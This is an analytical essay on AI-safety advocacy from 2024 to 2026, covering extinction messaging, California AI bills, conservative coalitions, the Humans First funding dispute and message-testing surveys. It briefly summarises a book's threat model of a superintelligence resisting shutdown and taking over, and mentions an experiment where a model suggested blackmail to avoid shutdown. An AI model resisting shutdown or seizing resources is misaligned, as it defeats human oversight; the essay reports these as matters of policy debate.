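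They also had surprising success with people they knew only through friends of friends, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost everyone they reached this way took the subject seriously, and most gave a solid endorsement.

This is fairly good evidence that serious people, including some with careers in defense, don't consider the subject absurd. It is much weaker evidence about politics, because seven is a very small number and Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to approach. Famous people they didn't know, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly didn't answer, and most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Soares tried to record every attempt, but his table "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall success rate.

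An endorsement also carries much less political risk than a vote, because a retired official can praise a book without having to defend a ban on superintelligence to donors or constituents. Soares himself reported that some elected officials had praised the book privately, but that no member of Congress was yet willing to do so in public. He took this to mean that society was ready for the conversation but had not started it.

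### Two readings of one defeat

When Soares's friends were drafting SB 1047, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. One of the drafters thought the veto had proved him wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a little more dilution might have saved it. Soares thought the bill had failed to get its point across because it was already too diluted. He accepted that the veto could not settle the question, since each of them had taken it as support for what they already believed.

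Newsom's objections to the bill's size and cost thresholds and its lack of an empirical basis don't fit either reading perfectly. Neither more talk of extinction nor simply making the bill milder would have met them. But a year later he signed the far milder SB 53, which gives the drafter some support. It isn't a clean test, because in the meantime experts Newsom had appointed had recommended much of what went into SB 53. It also tests only half of Soares's advice. SB 53 shows that a weaker demand can pass, but since both bills left out extinction, the outcome for a bill that named the danger plainly is still unknown.

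Soares tended to find politicians' remarks about AI encouraging. In January 2025 Cruz had asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. When Vance was later asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might continue. Some of Soares's friends thought these were bad signs, but he thought they were good ones because both men were at least discussing the real danger. He may be right, but if a dismissive question counts as progress, it is hard to see what response would count against his theory.

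Readers raised several objections in the comments under the essay. One asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger SB 1047, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly would not have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one built openly around extinction. As far as he could remember, he had expected that bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. This largely concedes the objection, since his friends had been trying to pass a law and he was judging the bill by its effect on public understanding.

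The same reader thought that officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved, regardless of what advocates had said to them. Soares replied that congressional staff had been surprisingly open as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner predated the models that changed the mood in Washington. Another reader, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered fierce resistance then to printing the word "extinction" and said that the resistance had since disappeared. The endorsements had surprised the SB 1047 drafter, who similarly said that success with blunt language in 2025 did not prove it would have worked two years earlier.

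Not everyone who speaks honestly will give Soares's message, either. A reader who put the risk at about 25 percent, far below Soares's estimate, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. He drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah had to go but gave too little thought to what would follow. To speak frankly, he would have to add the kind of qualification that Soares thought had weakened the movement.

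Another reader doubted that building superintelligence would kill everyone but agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their views. An advocate could say with complete confidence that the threat was real and that society was doing too little about it. This seems to be the most useful version of Soares's advice, because it separates how firmly a person speaks from how extreme the claim is. Following it would have ruled out the Action Fund's silence in March.

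Soares also told advocates to appeal to the authority of Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, much as the 2023 statement had. A skeptical reader called this cherry-picking, pointing out that other experts disagreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That autumn, leading researchers backed an Anthropic employee who had warned of extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

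### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Its title states its conclusion, and its argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and they can't read its motives from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because training rewards what a model does, the model may end up wanting something that merely produced good behavior during training. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but left them with desires, such as a taste for sweetness, that they now satisfy in ways that don't help them reproduce.

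They then suppose that such a system becomes far more capable than people. Even without hating anyone, it could probably get more of whatever it wanted by using the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would have reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. They expect humanity to lose that conflict. Engineers usually learn from failure, but here they would have to succeed on the first attempt because failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

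It is fairly uncontroversial that training can produce goals nobody intended, but much less certain that those goals would be so alien as to leave no room for people, or that developers would learn too little from weaker systems to correct the problem in time. Several people who supported Soares's call for frankness didn't believe that everyone would die.

The book does pass his test about remedies, since Yudkowsky and Soares ask for no less than their warning implies. They want an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that governments should be ready to destroy an illegal data center if nothing else works. But the size of these demands also gave politicians a reason to keep their distance, even if they found the warning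 convincing.

The book became a New York Times best seller, as Soares had hoped. Public discussion also grew more open. By the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had appeared with Jeffrey Ladish in a widely watched video about the threat of superhuman AI. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI could escape human control. The book was probably one of several causes of this change, since AI was advancing quickly and people were growing angry with AI companies for other reasons.

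Blunt talk of extinction also had a drawback, because after an attack in the spring of 2026 the industry could present such talk as dangerous in itself. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Inquirer found that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Those posts don't establish that the book inspired the attack, and the book proposes action by governments, not individuals.

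### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and under control, and strong public support. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition had no end date. It was also broader than the moratorium the institute had proposed in March, because it covered all superintelligence, whether or not its developers thought they could control it.

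Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed along with Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one, which called for a stop to what they were trying to do rather than only for making a risk a priority.

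The institute's statement contained only a policy demand. Extinction appeared only in the introduction, last in a list of concerns that also included people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom and dignity. A signatory could want the ban for any of these reasons, which probably helps explain why Bannon and Rice both signed. Their signatures are therefore not good evidence that either of them expected AI to kill everyone.

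The institute went further in this direction the following spring, when it gathered allies behind a declaration whose priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. Labor unions and a conservative think tank signed it. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, was delighted that Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing", though not all of them shared the movement's worst fears.

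### ControlAI in Parliament and on YouTube

ControlAI took its campaign directly to politicians, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had publicly supported it. They included members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They backed a statement that cited warnings of extinction from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, described superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and called for the British government to introduce the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful AI systems.

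In June, Soares had no such public commitments from serving politicians. Now more than 100 had signed a text that mentioned extinction, though they were well under a tenth of those who could have. Taking this position publicly was less risky in Britain, where the technology secretary had also warned about losing control of AI, than it was for a Republican in Congress.

The campaign is also evidence against Soares's second argument, that politicians become suspicious when a warning comes with a remedy that seems too small for the danger. ControlAI believed that nobody should build superintelligence, but in Britain it paired its warning with a request for regulation that the governing party had already accepted in principle. Politicians still signed, but they did not get the regulation they asked for, and the government's AI bill remained stalled.

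ControlAI had more trouble reaching the public. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. It reached far more people by paying established creators to cover the subject. One paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science program, got 1.8 million. One of the videos it made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

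This approach was new for a movement whose donors had spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators if they devoted 60 percent of their work to AI's effects on society. Ladish told them that he had learned to avoid jargon and tell strangers, "I think we might all die", and that people usually then wanted to hear more.

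Exaggeration can also help a video reach millions of people. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He found a detail in the company's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. Soares had asked people to stop understating what they believed, but a creator whose income depends on views has a reason to exaggerate. That could damage the movement's reputation for accuracy, which it needs when it talks about extinction.

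A video view also does not mean that the viewer has changed their mind. Hank Green, who co-created SciShow and took ControlAI's money for the episode, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Some communications researchers doubted that the subject could produce a mass movement. *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that campaigns centered on existential risk have not led to sustained public action. In early 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest ever, in London, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

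## November 2024 to May 2026: making the case to conservatives

From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, so a group that wanted a federal law on AI needed Republican votes. Few people in the AI safety movement were well placed to ask for them. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists, and fewer than 2 percent called themselves conservative. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its staff.

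The advocates who tried anyway relied mainly on three arguments: that safer AI would keep America ahead, that nobody should trust the big technology companies, and that people should not build a machine to take their place in God's creation. The choice of argument affected which allies they could win, because a technology investor who liked the argument about American power would probably dislike the one about technology companies.

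### Supremacy through safety

AE Studio had been pitching to Republican lawmakers for months before the 2024 election, and described its approach that November in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024). AI researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio based its case on the hope of negative taxes, meaning techniques that would make a model more useful by making it safer. If such techniques exist, a government that wants the best AI has a selfish reason to fund them, and "investing in alignment is investing in US tech leadership".

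AE Studio applied the same reasoning to the race with China, arguing that an AI nobody could control would threaten American sovereignty "just as much as a Chinese-built one". The United States therefore had to be first to build an AI that stayed under American control. The company recommended a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and assured conservatives that they would not have to slow AI down or restrict open models.

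In meetings, AE Studio began with technical basics, such as how little developers know about what happens inside their models. It then described weak security at the leading AI companies and Chinese theft of their secrets. By its account, congressional staff were often alarmed and proposed remedies themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute. It also concluded that the movement needed genuine conservatives to speak for it, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

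This account is encouraging, but it comes from an interested party. AE Studio admitted that it did the kind of research it wanted the government to fund, and it did not name any lawmaker who had committed to anything. The argument also fails if safety turns out to be expensive. A Republican who supports alignment because it makes AI more capable has no reason to support a safeguard that delays a profitable model by a year. AE Studio expected the new government to reject any significant cost, so it had changed its demands, leaving out the pauses and limits on open models that other groups wanted.

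### Distrust of Big Tech

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger with a background in theology, covered technology for *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast. He mainly criticized transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to escape the limits of being human, which he thought was far too common in Silicon Valley. He told Woolf that he objected to parents trusting AI companies enough to "hand over their children's minds to tech oligarchs". On the night the compromise over the moratorium on state AI laws collapsed, Bannon said that "you just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade".

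According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced of the safety groups' central fear, that AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought the "doomers'" warnings might be exaggerated but were compelling enough to build a movement on. Bannon told CNN that Allen was "perfect" for working-class audiences, partly because of his Southern manner.

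AE Studio had hoped Elon Musk would be an ally in the administration and that investors like Marc Andreessen might pay for alignment research. Allen and Bannon saw rich technologists as the problem. Their argument can justify expensive rules more easily than AE Studio's, because voters who think AI companies are too powerful may be glad to see them slow down. But the argument gives no special reason to worry about frontier models. The same voters might be just as angry about social media or a data center near their homes.

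Established conservative organizations also took up the argument. In 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and others formed the Alliance for a Better Future to oppose what its chief executive called "regulatory and legal amnesty" for AI companies. The group planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. Its launch video included the question, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" That question could have come from a safety group, but several of the coalition's members were family policy groups with their own reasons for wanting stricter rules.

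### Humanity's place in creation

Brendan Steinhauser, who led the Alliance for Secure AI, thought religion explained conservative unease better than economics did. He told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made humans in his image and that nothing else should supersede them. "It's [about] man's place in the cosmos," he said. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, described the attempt to build something greater than the human mind as "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

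In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, made a gentler version of the case to Trump in an open letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on his evangelical advisory board in 2016. They told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence". They wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". More than 30 people eventually signed, including the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

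Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the Future of Life Institute had shared the letter with journalists. The letter's line about uncontrollable machines closely matched the institute's position. But the institute had asked the White House in March for a moratorium on such systems, while the pastors suggested only an advisory council with some religious members. The pastors also insisted that America had to win the AI race, but did not explain how it could do so without building the smarter-than-human machines that the leading companies were racing to build.

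In principle, the religious argument supports a stronger demand than the pastors made, because someone who considers superintelligence blasphemous would object to it even if it worked perfectly. Most safety advocates object because they expect it to go wrong, and would accept it if developers could prove it safe. Someone who objects on religious grounds could therefore support a ban for longer than the safety groups would, but would be an unreliable ally for anyone who hoped to build a safe superintelligence later.

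Religious support extended beyond evangelicals. In November 2025, when Congress was again considering preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation circulated a letter from faith leaders (2025). Its signatories included at least nine rabbis, the editorial director of an evangelical ministry and a representative of a Latter-day Saint journal.

### The groups behind the arguments

Three organizations made much of the case in Washington, and they combined the arguments freely. One was the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He had also co-written a report on frontier AI for the State Department and commented regularly on Fox News. In 2024 he and Steinhauser founded a super PAC on AI safety, according to VentureBeat's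 *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*.

The network hired the firm Skyline Capitol to lobby for it. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists four filings, totaling $130,000, on the opportunities and risks of transformative AI, including "uncontrolled superintelligence". A registration with the U.S. Senate that describes its subject in almost the same words lists three lobbyists: Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman from Utah until 2023, and two former aides to Republican politicians.

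These filings are useful evidence because nobody writes them to win over voters. They show that a group could hire Republican lobbyists and still name loss of control as its concern, though the Action Fund's summary for the White House did not name it. In a funding appeal, the network also said it was having "relatively frank discussions" about the risks with policymakers, and gave Beall's briefing of House Democrats on superintelligence as an example.

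Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI focused more on public opinion, including in churches. After hearing about a marriage damaged by an AI companion, an Austin pastor named Grayston invited the leader of the Alliance's sister organization to speak to his congregation. Grayston then began warning other churches about AI and helped write educational materials for faith leaders. The Miami Herald reports that the sister organization receives donations from some people with ties to effective altruism.

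Americans for Responsible Innovation was the least conservative of the three. Its president, Brad Carson, was a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who also helped lead Public First Action, a political nonprofit, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). He adjusted to the administration by praising it when he could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent to Trump on May 11, first commends a reported plan to screen frontier models before release, then argues for mandatory oversight on national security grounds. The group says in the letter that it has "long advocated" such evaluations, so it was reframing an existing demand.

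### How receptive Republicans were

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, thought Republicans were more open to AI safety arguments than they seemed. He said the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting for the White House's official position, which he expected the AI Action Plan to reveal in July. He attributed most Republican opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done.

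He blamed part of the problem on advocates who had pressed Biden for an executive order, which, unlike a bill, could not have Republican cosponsors. He thought safety groups should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. One defender of the order replied that it had made safety evaluations more prominent, and that going to the president was reasonable for people who expected Congress to do nothing.

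Unlike most of his critics, Green-Lowe knew these staff members, but a congressional aide who says "we're waiting for the White House" may be politely turning a lobbyist down. Green-Lowe also needed to show that his group was making progress. The center's traditional donors had declined to continue funding it, and he had warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found more money.

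Some Republicans acted without waiting for Trump's approval. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. That September Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the moratorium, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a program at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, according to Legis1. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already knows how to test dangerous technology in secret. Hawley's bill went well beyond what the White House wanted, which suggests that he was responding to voters or his own convictions rather than to a signal from Trump.

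The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that supports federal preemption, complained in *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruists were "replicating" California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, all of which had Republican governors. As an opponent, the group had good reason to exaggerate the movement's reach, but its complaint is some evidence that laws on frontier developers were no longer only a Democratic project.

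### Miller's speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, tailored his message to his audience more than the lobbyists did. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. Miller published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

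Miller began with extinction and estimated the risk at well over 50 percent. He soon moved on because he had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about it and thought it too speculative or distant. This counts against Nate Soares's theory that listeners shrug off extinction because advocates sound embarrassed about it, since Miller was not embarrassed.

He spent the rest of the talk describing what would happen if everything went as the AI companies hoped. He said superintelligent tutors would teach children the "Bay Area leftist" values of their makers. AI would take every job, including any new ones, and families would live on welfare. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and would multiply much faster than people. Young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones, and the machines would become a false god.

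He called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. To those who feared that China would go ahead anyway, he answered that the race would end in disaster for both the United States and China. Once both governments saw this, he argued, neither would have a reason to cheat on a ban, because a secret superintelligence would destroy the country that built it. This argument holds if both governments are nearly certain of disaster, but a leader who put the risk at 10 percent might still be tempted to cheat.

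Miller thus asked conservatives for at least as much as MIRI did, and adapted only his reasons to suit them. He also asked his audience to treat the developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He listed "Rationalists" among those who saw superintelligence as a new god, although many in the rationalist community, an intellectual movement with roots in the Bay Area, had spent years warning against it.

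When Miller posted the talk on LessWrong, the community's main forum, Kaj Sotala objected, though he had expected to welcome an appeal to conservatives in their own terms. He thought much of the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including a good part of the safety movement. He thought listeners who believed Miller would be less likely to trust the people who knew most about technical safety and AI governance.

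Miller answered that stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have", and that technical safety research often just made AI companies look responsible. If he is right about the research, the loss of trust matters less. But his own case for extinction risk relied on Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, so he was asking his audience to believe these executives about the danger while regarding them as traitors. The speech was also hard to use outside conservative circles. A Democrat who wanted the same ban would have had to explain the passages on immigrants and "our political enemies", and any Republican who worked with that Democrat would have had to justify doing so.

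### Humans First

Humans First tried to avoid this problem by speaking to the left and the right at once. Allen had met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and he told Transformer that they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and the center gave it an initial loan. The group was to have a left wing, led by the progressive organizer Alexander McCoy, and a right wing.

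People at the center asked Steinhauser who could lead the conservatives, and he recommended Amy Kremer. She had helped start the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and founded Women for Trump. She had also promoted the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. She helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but took no part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her as "a woman of action" who could draw crowds. Her record made it nearly impossible to accuse her of disloyalty to Trump.

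The group held nine town halls in March. In Florida, Kremer led supporters to the office of the House speaker to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. In New York, 50 to 75 people met in a church on the Upper West Side. Organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

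The New York meeting was less politically balanced than intended. The three organizers who spoke all came from the left, Spitfire News reported, and the audience seemed to lean the same way. Allen sat in a back corner. The speakers raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, but the audience talked more about jobs, children's learning and patients who asked chatbots for advice.

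During the meeting, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared an essay on X that attacked the group as a front. His post got more than 21 million views, and Musk called the essay "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy". Kremer became its chair. She told the Washington Examiner in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan had been a good idea in theory, but that the left and right differed too much in how they worked and spoke to their supporters. The left wing began to separate into its own organization, and McCoy and Allen departed. Allen had wanted to work across party lines. He conceded to Transformer that this might be "a pipe dream", but said he had never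 been shy about pursuing one.

In mid-May a new group, Humans First, sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures, including those of Kremer, Bannon, Steinhauser and about three dozen church leaders. The letter compared frontier AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public. Its examples of danger were bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets, all of which had appeared in the national security arguments of 2025. The signatories wanted mandatory testing and government approval before companies released potentially dangerous models.

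Government approval would amount to a licensing system, close to the permits that the Center for AI Policy had proposed in 2024 and much stricter than SB 53. Trump's most loyal supporters were asking for more than the Action Fund had been willing to request a year earlier. But Axios reported in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) that even administration officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. When Trump signed an order on frontier models in June, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to him, praised it for keeping tests "voluntary", in Mahmood's *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026).

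Humans First then turned to data centers, an issue that could draw crowds. It called a national day of protest against them for July 18, with rallies in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). In October it published a policy platform that combined export controls with visa restrictions, Gold reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026). Safety groups had proposed export controls for years, but the visa restrictions were new to their agenda and owed more to the populists' quarrel with Silicon Valley over foreign workers.

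### The accusation of hidden funding

The essay Sacks shared was *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier. An "astroturf" campaign is one made to look as if it came from ordinary people. Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not persuade conservatives themselves, so they had built a group that did not look like theirs. He wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the beliefs of an authentic movement, a line the Washington Examiner quoted. He also noted that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

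He was right about the group's origin. Staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded it, lent it money and looked for a conservative to represent it. His claim that they had hidden this seems only partly right. He said the founders' names were missing from the group's website, but when Spitfire News asked about funding in March, an organizer replied that the center had incubated the group.

Kremer rejected the accusation. She said that Moskovitz had not given money to the center for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She told Transformer that she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. Her statements about Moskovitz may be literally true, but they omit that his foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early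 2024, and that the center had lent money to Humans First. The group had not repaid the loan by August 2026. Kremer would not say how large it was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

Schachtel had much less support for his claim that the group was a "censorship vehicle". The May letter called for tests of dangerous abilities, not control over models' output. He also assumed that the conservatives were dupes, but Allen told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and he had attacked transhumanism on *War Room* for years.

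The protests were not astroturfed either. In July, more than 30 people demonstrated against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, through wildfire smoke and flooding. Local residents had organized the campaign, and most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. But if the protesters did not know what Humans First stood for, their anger about a data center is weak evidence of support for testing frontier models.

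Transformer disclosed that it is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. It has also criticized secrecy on its own side, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Humans First would have lost little by being open, since opponents found the connection within weeks of its launch. It would have been better to publish the size of the loan on the first day.

The Bull Moose Project made a much broader accusation, claiming that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and that the movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". The total is an opponent's figure, and it does not measure spending on AI policy, because about two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and other work unrelated to AI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy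 Is Brewing* adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with a conservative institute to which Trump gave $1 million.

Still, the safety groups did hire Republican lobbyists, which makes the complaint awkward for them. Every lobby hires people its audience will listen to, and AE Studio had openly recommended doing so. The practice is deceptive only when the messenger doesn't believe the message or hides who is paying. AE Studio was therefore right to warn against pretend conservatives, and the unanswered questions about the loan did more damage than Kremer's connection with the center.

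### Populists or the tech right

Anton Leicht, who had argued that the groups would have to make concessions to win bipartisan support, favored a bargain with the "tech right", the other wing of Trump's coalition. This wing consisted of the investors and officials around Sacks who wanted a single national policy on AI. Under the bargain, safety groups would accept preemption, and in return Congress would pass federal rules for frontier developers.

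Each side had something the other wanted. The tech right had access to the president but had twice failed to get preemption through Congress. The safety groups wanted a national standard for frontier models and had little stake in most of the other state laws that preemption would remove. A national standard need not have required the companies to change much, since Anthropic had said that SB 53 mostly formalized what it and many competitors already did.

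The populists had helped stop a bill in July 2025, and in May 2026 they asked for stricter controls than the tech right was likely to accept. But they had not shown that they could pass a bill, and their supporters could campaign on data centers or foreign workers instead, as Humans First did.

If the safety groups had struck a deal on preemption, they would have lost many of these allies, along with the children's advocates, faith leaders and Democrats who had joined them to defend state laws. A deal would also have required trust, because states would lose their powers as soon as the law passed, while enforcement of the new federal rules would depend on an administration that disliked regulation. Social conservatives had already tried an alliance with the technology industry under Trump, and Ehrett's *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (2026) judged that they had been "taken for a ride".

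The people Leicht wanted to bargain with were not obviously interested. Sacks had spread the attack on Humans First, and the Bull Moose Project wanted "aggressive federal preemption" and closer scrutiny of safety groups but offered nothing in exchange. By August 2026 Sacks had moved to an advisory role and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had left the White House, so a deal with them might not have bound their successors.

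## 2025 and 2026: what message tests and surveys found

By early 2026, the safety groups were describing AI as a threat to national security, children, humanity's place in creation and human survival. They had chosen these messages mostly by judgment and anecdote. Soares, for example, had relied on a dinner conversation and a list of people who praised his book. Meanwhile, researchers had begun testing some of the messages on thousands of people, and pollsters were asking the public what they feared and what they wanted governments to do.

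The results are easy to misread because the studies measure different things. Concern is how worried people are. Support is whether they favor a policy when a pollster describes it to them. Willingness to act is whether they would do something themselves, such as sign a petition or write to a politician. All three differ from salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, so someone can worry about AI and want strict laws but still vote based on grocery prices.

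### What makes people willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches social movements, ran a trial whose plan and hypotheses it had registered in advance. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then scored each harm on an index of how willing readers were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14.

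No message persuades everyone, so a top score of exactly 100 implies a relative scale, with the most effective harm at the top. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Such a scale shows the order of the messages but can exaggerate the distance between them. In a hypothetical survey, people rate their willingness to act from 1 to 7, and a researcher converts average ratings between 4.0 and 4.5 to an index from 0 to 100. A message that averaged 4.07 would score 14 and one that averaged 4.5 would score 100, although they were less than half a point apart. A campaigner therefore can't tell from the index alone how many supporters an extinction message would lose.

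More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, whatever they had read. The news may also have influenced the answers. Participants wrote much more about child safety in the week when the scandal over Grok's sexual images peaked.

*From catastrophic to concrete* describes an American test with a similar result. Its lead author, Philip Trippenbach, works for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media to raise concern about AI. In October 2025 he and his co-authors tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents each answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each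 time, so they saw each message about three times on average. This method prevents people from calling everything important, but it too only compares messages with one another.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall, but respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six, so the paper's abstract slightly exaggerates when it says existential risk came last "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which gives some support to the decision by some groups to talk to Republicans about bioweapons.

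The study tested only three messages per theme, so a single message could affect a theme's overall result. One strange sentence, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore", lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. A different sentence about extinction might also have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than a message's style, but they acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible wordings.

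The same message did worst in the British and American tests, but different messages did best. Jobs came first in the United States and did only moderately well in Britain. Environmental harm came first in Britain but was not among the themes in the American tests, and the British trial did not test harm to children from AI companions as a separate subject. People in the American focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs could therefore struggle to get people to attend meetings even if many of them are worried.

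### Why extinction might be a weak message

*From catastrophic to concrete* offers three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. When they can't, they tend to defend their existing beliefs. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore get their attention and then make them dismiss the argument.

The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Many extinction scenarios depend on AI that speeds up its own development. A person who imagines steady progress will expect the danger to come decades later than it does in these scenarios and will see little reason to act now.

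The third is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest comparisons are films about killer robots.

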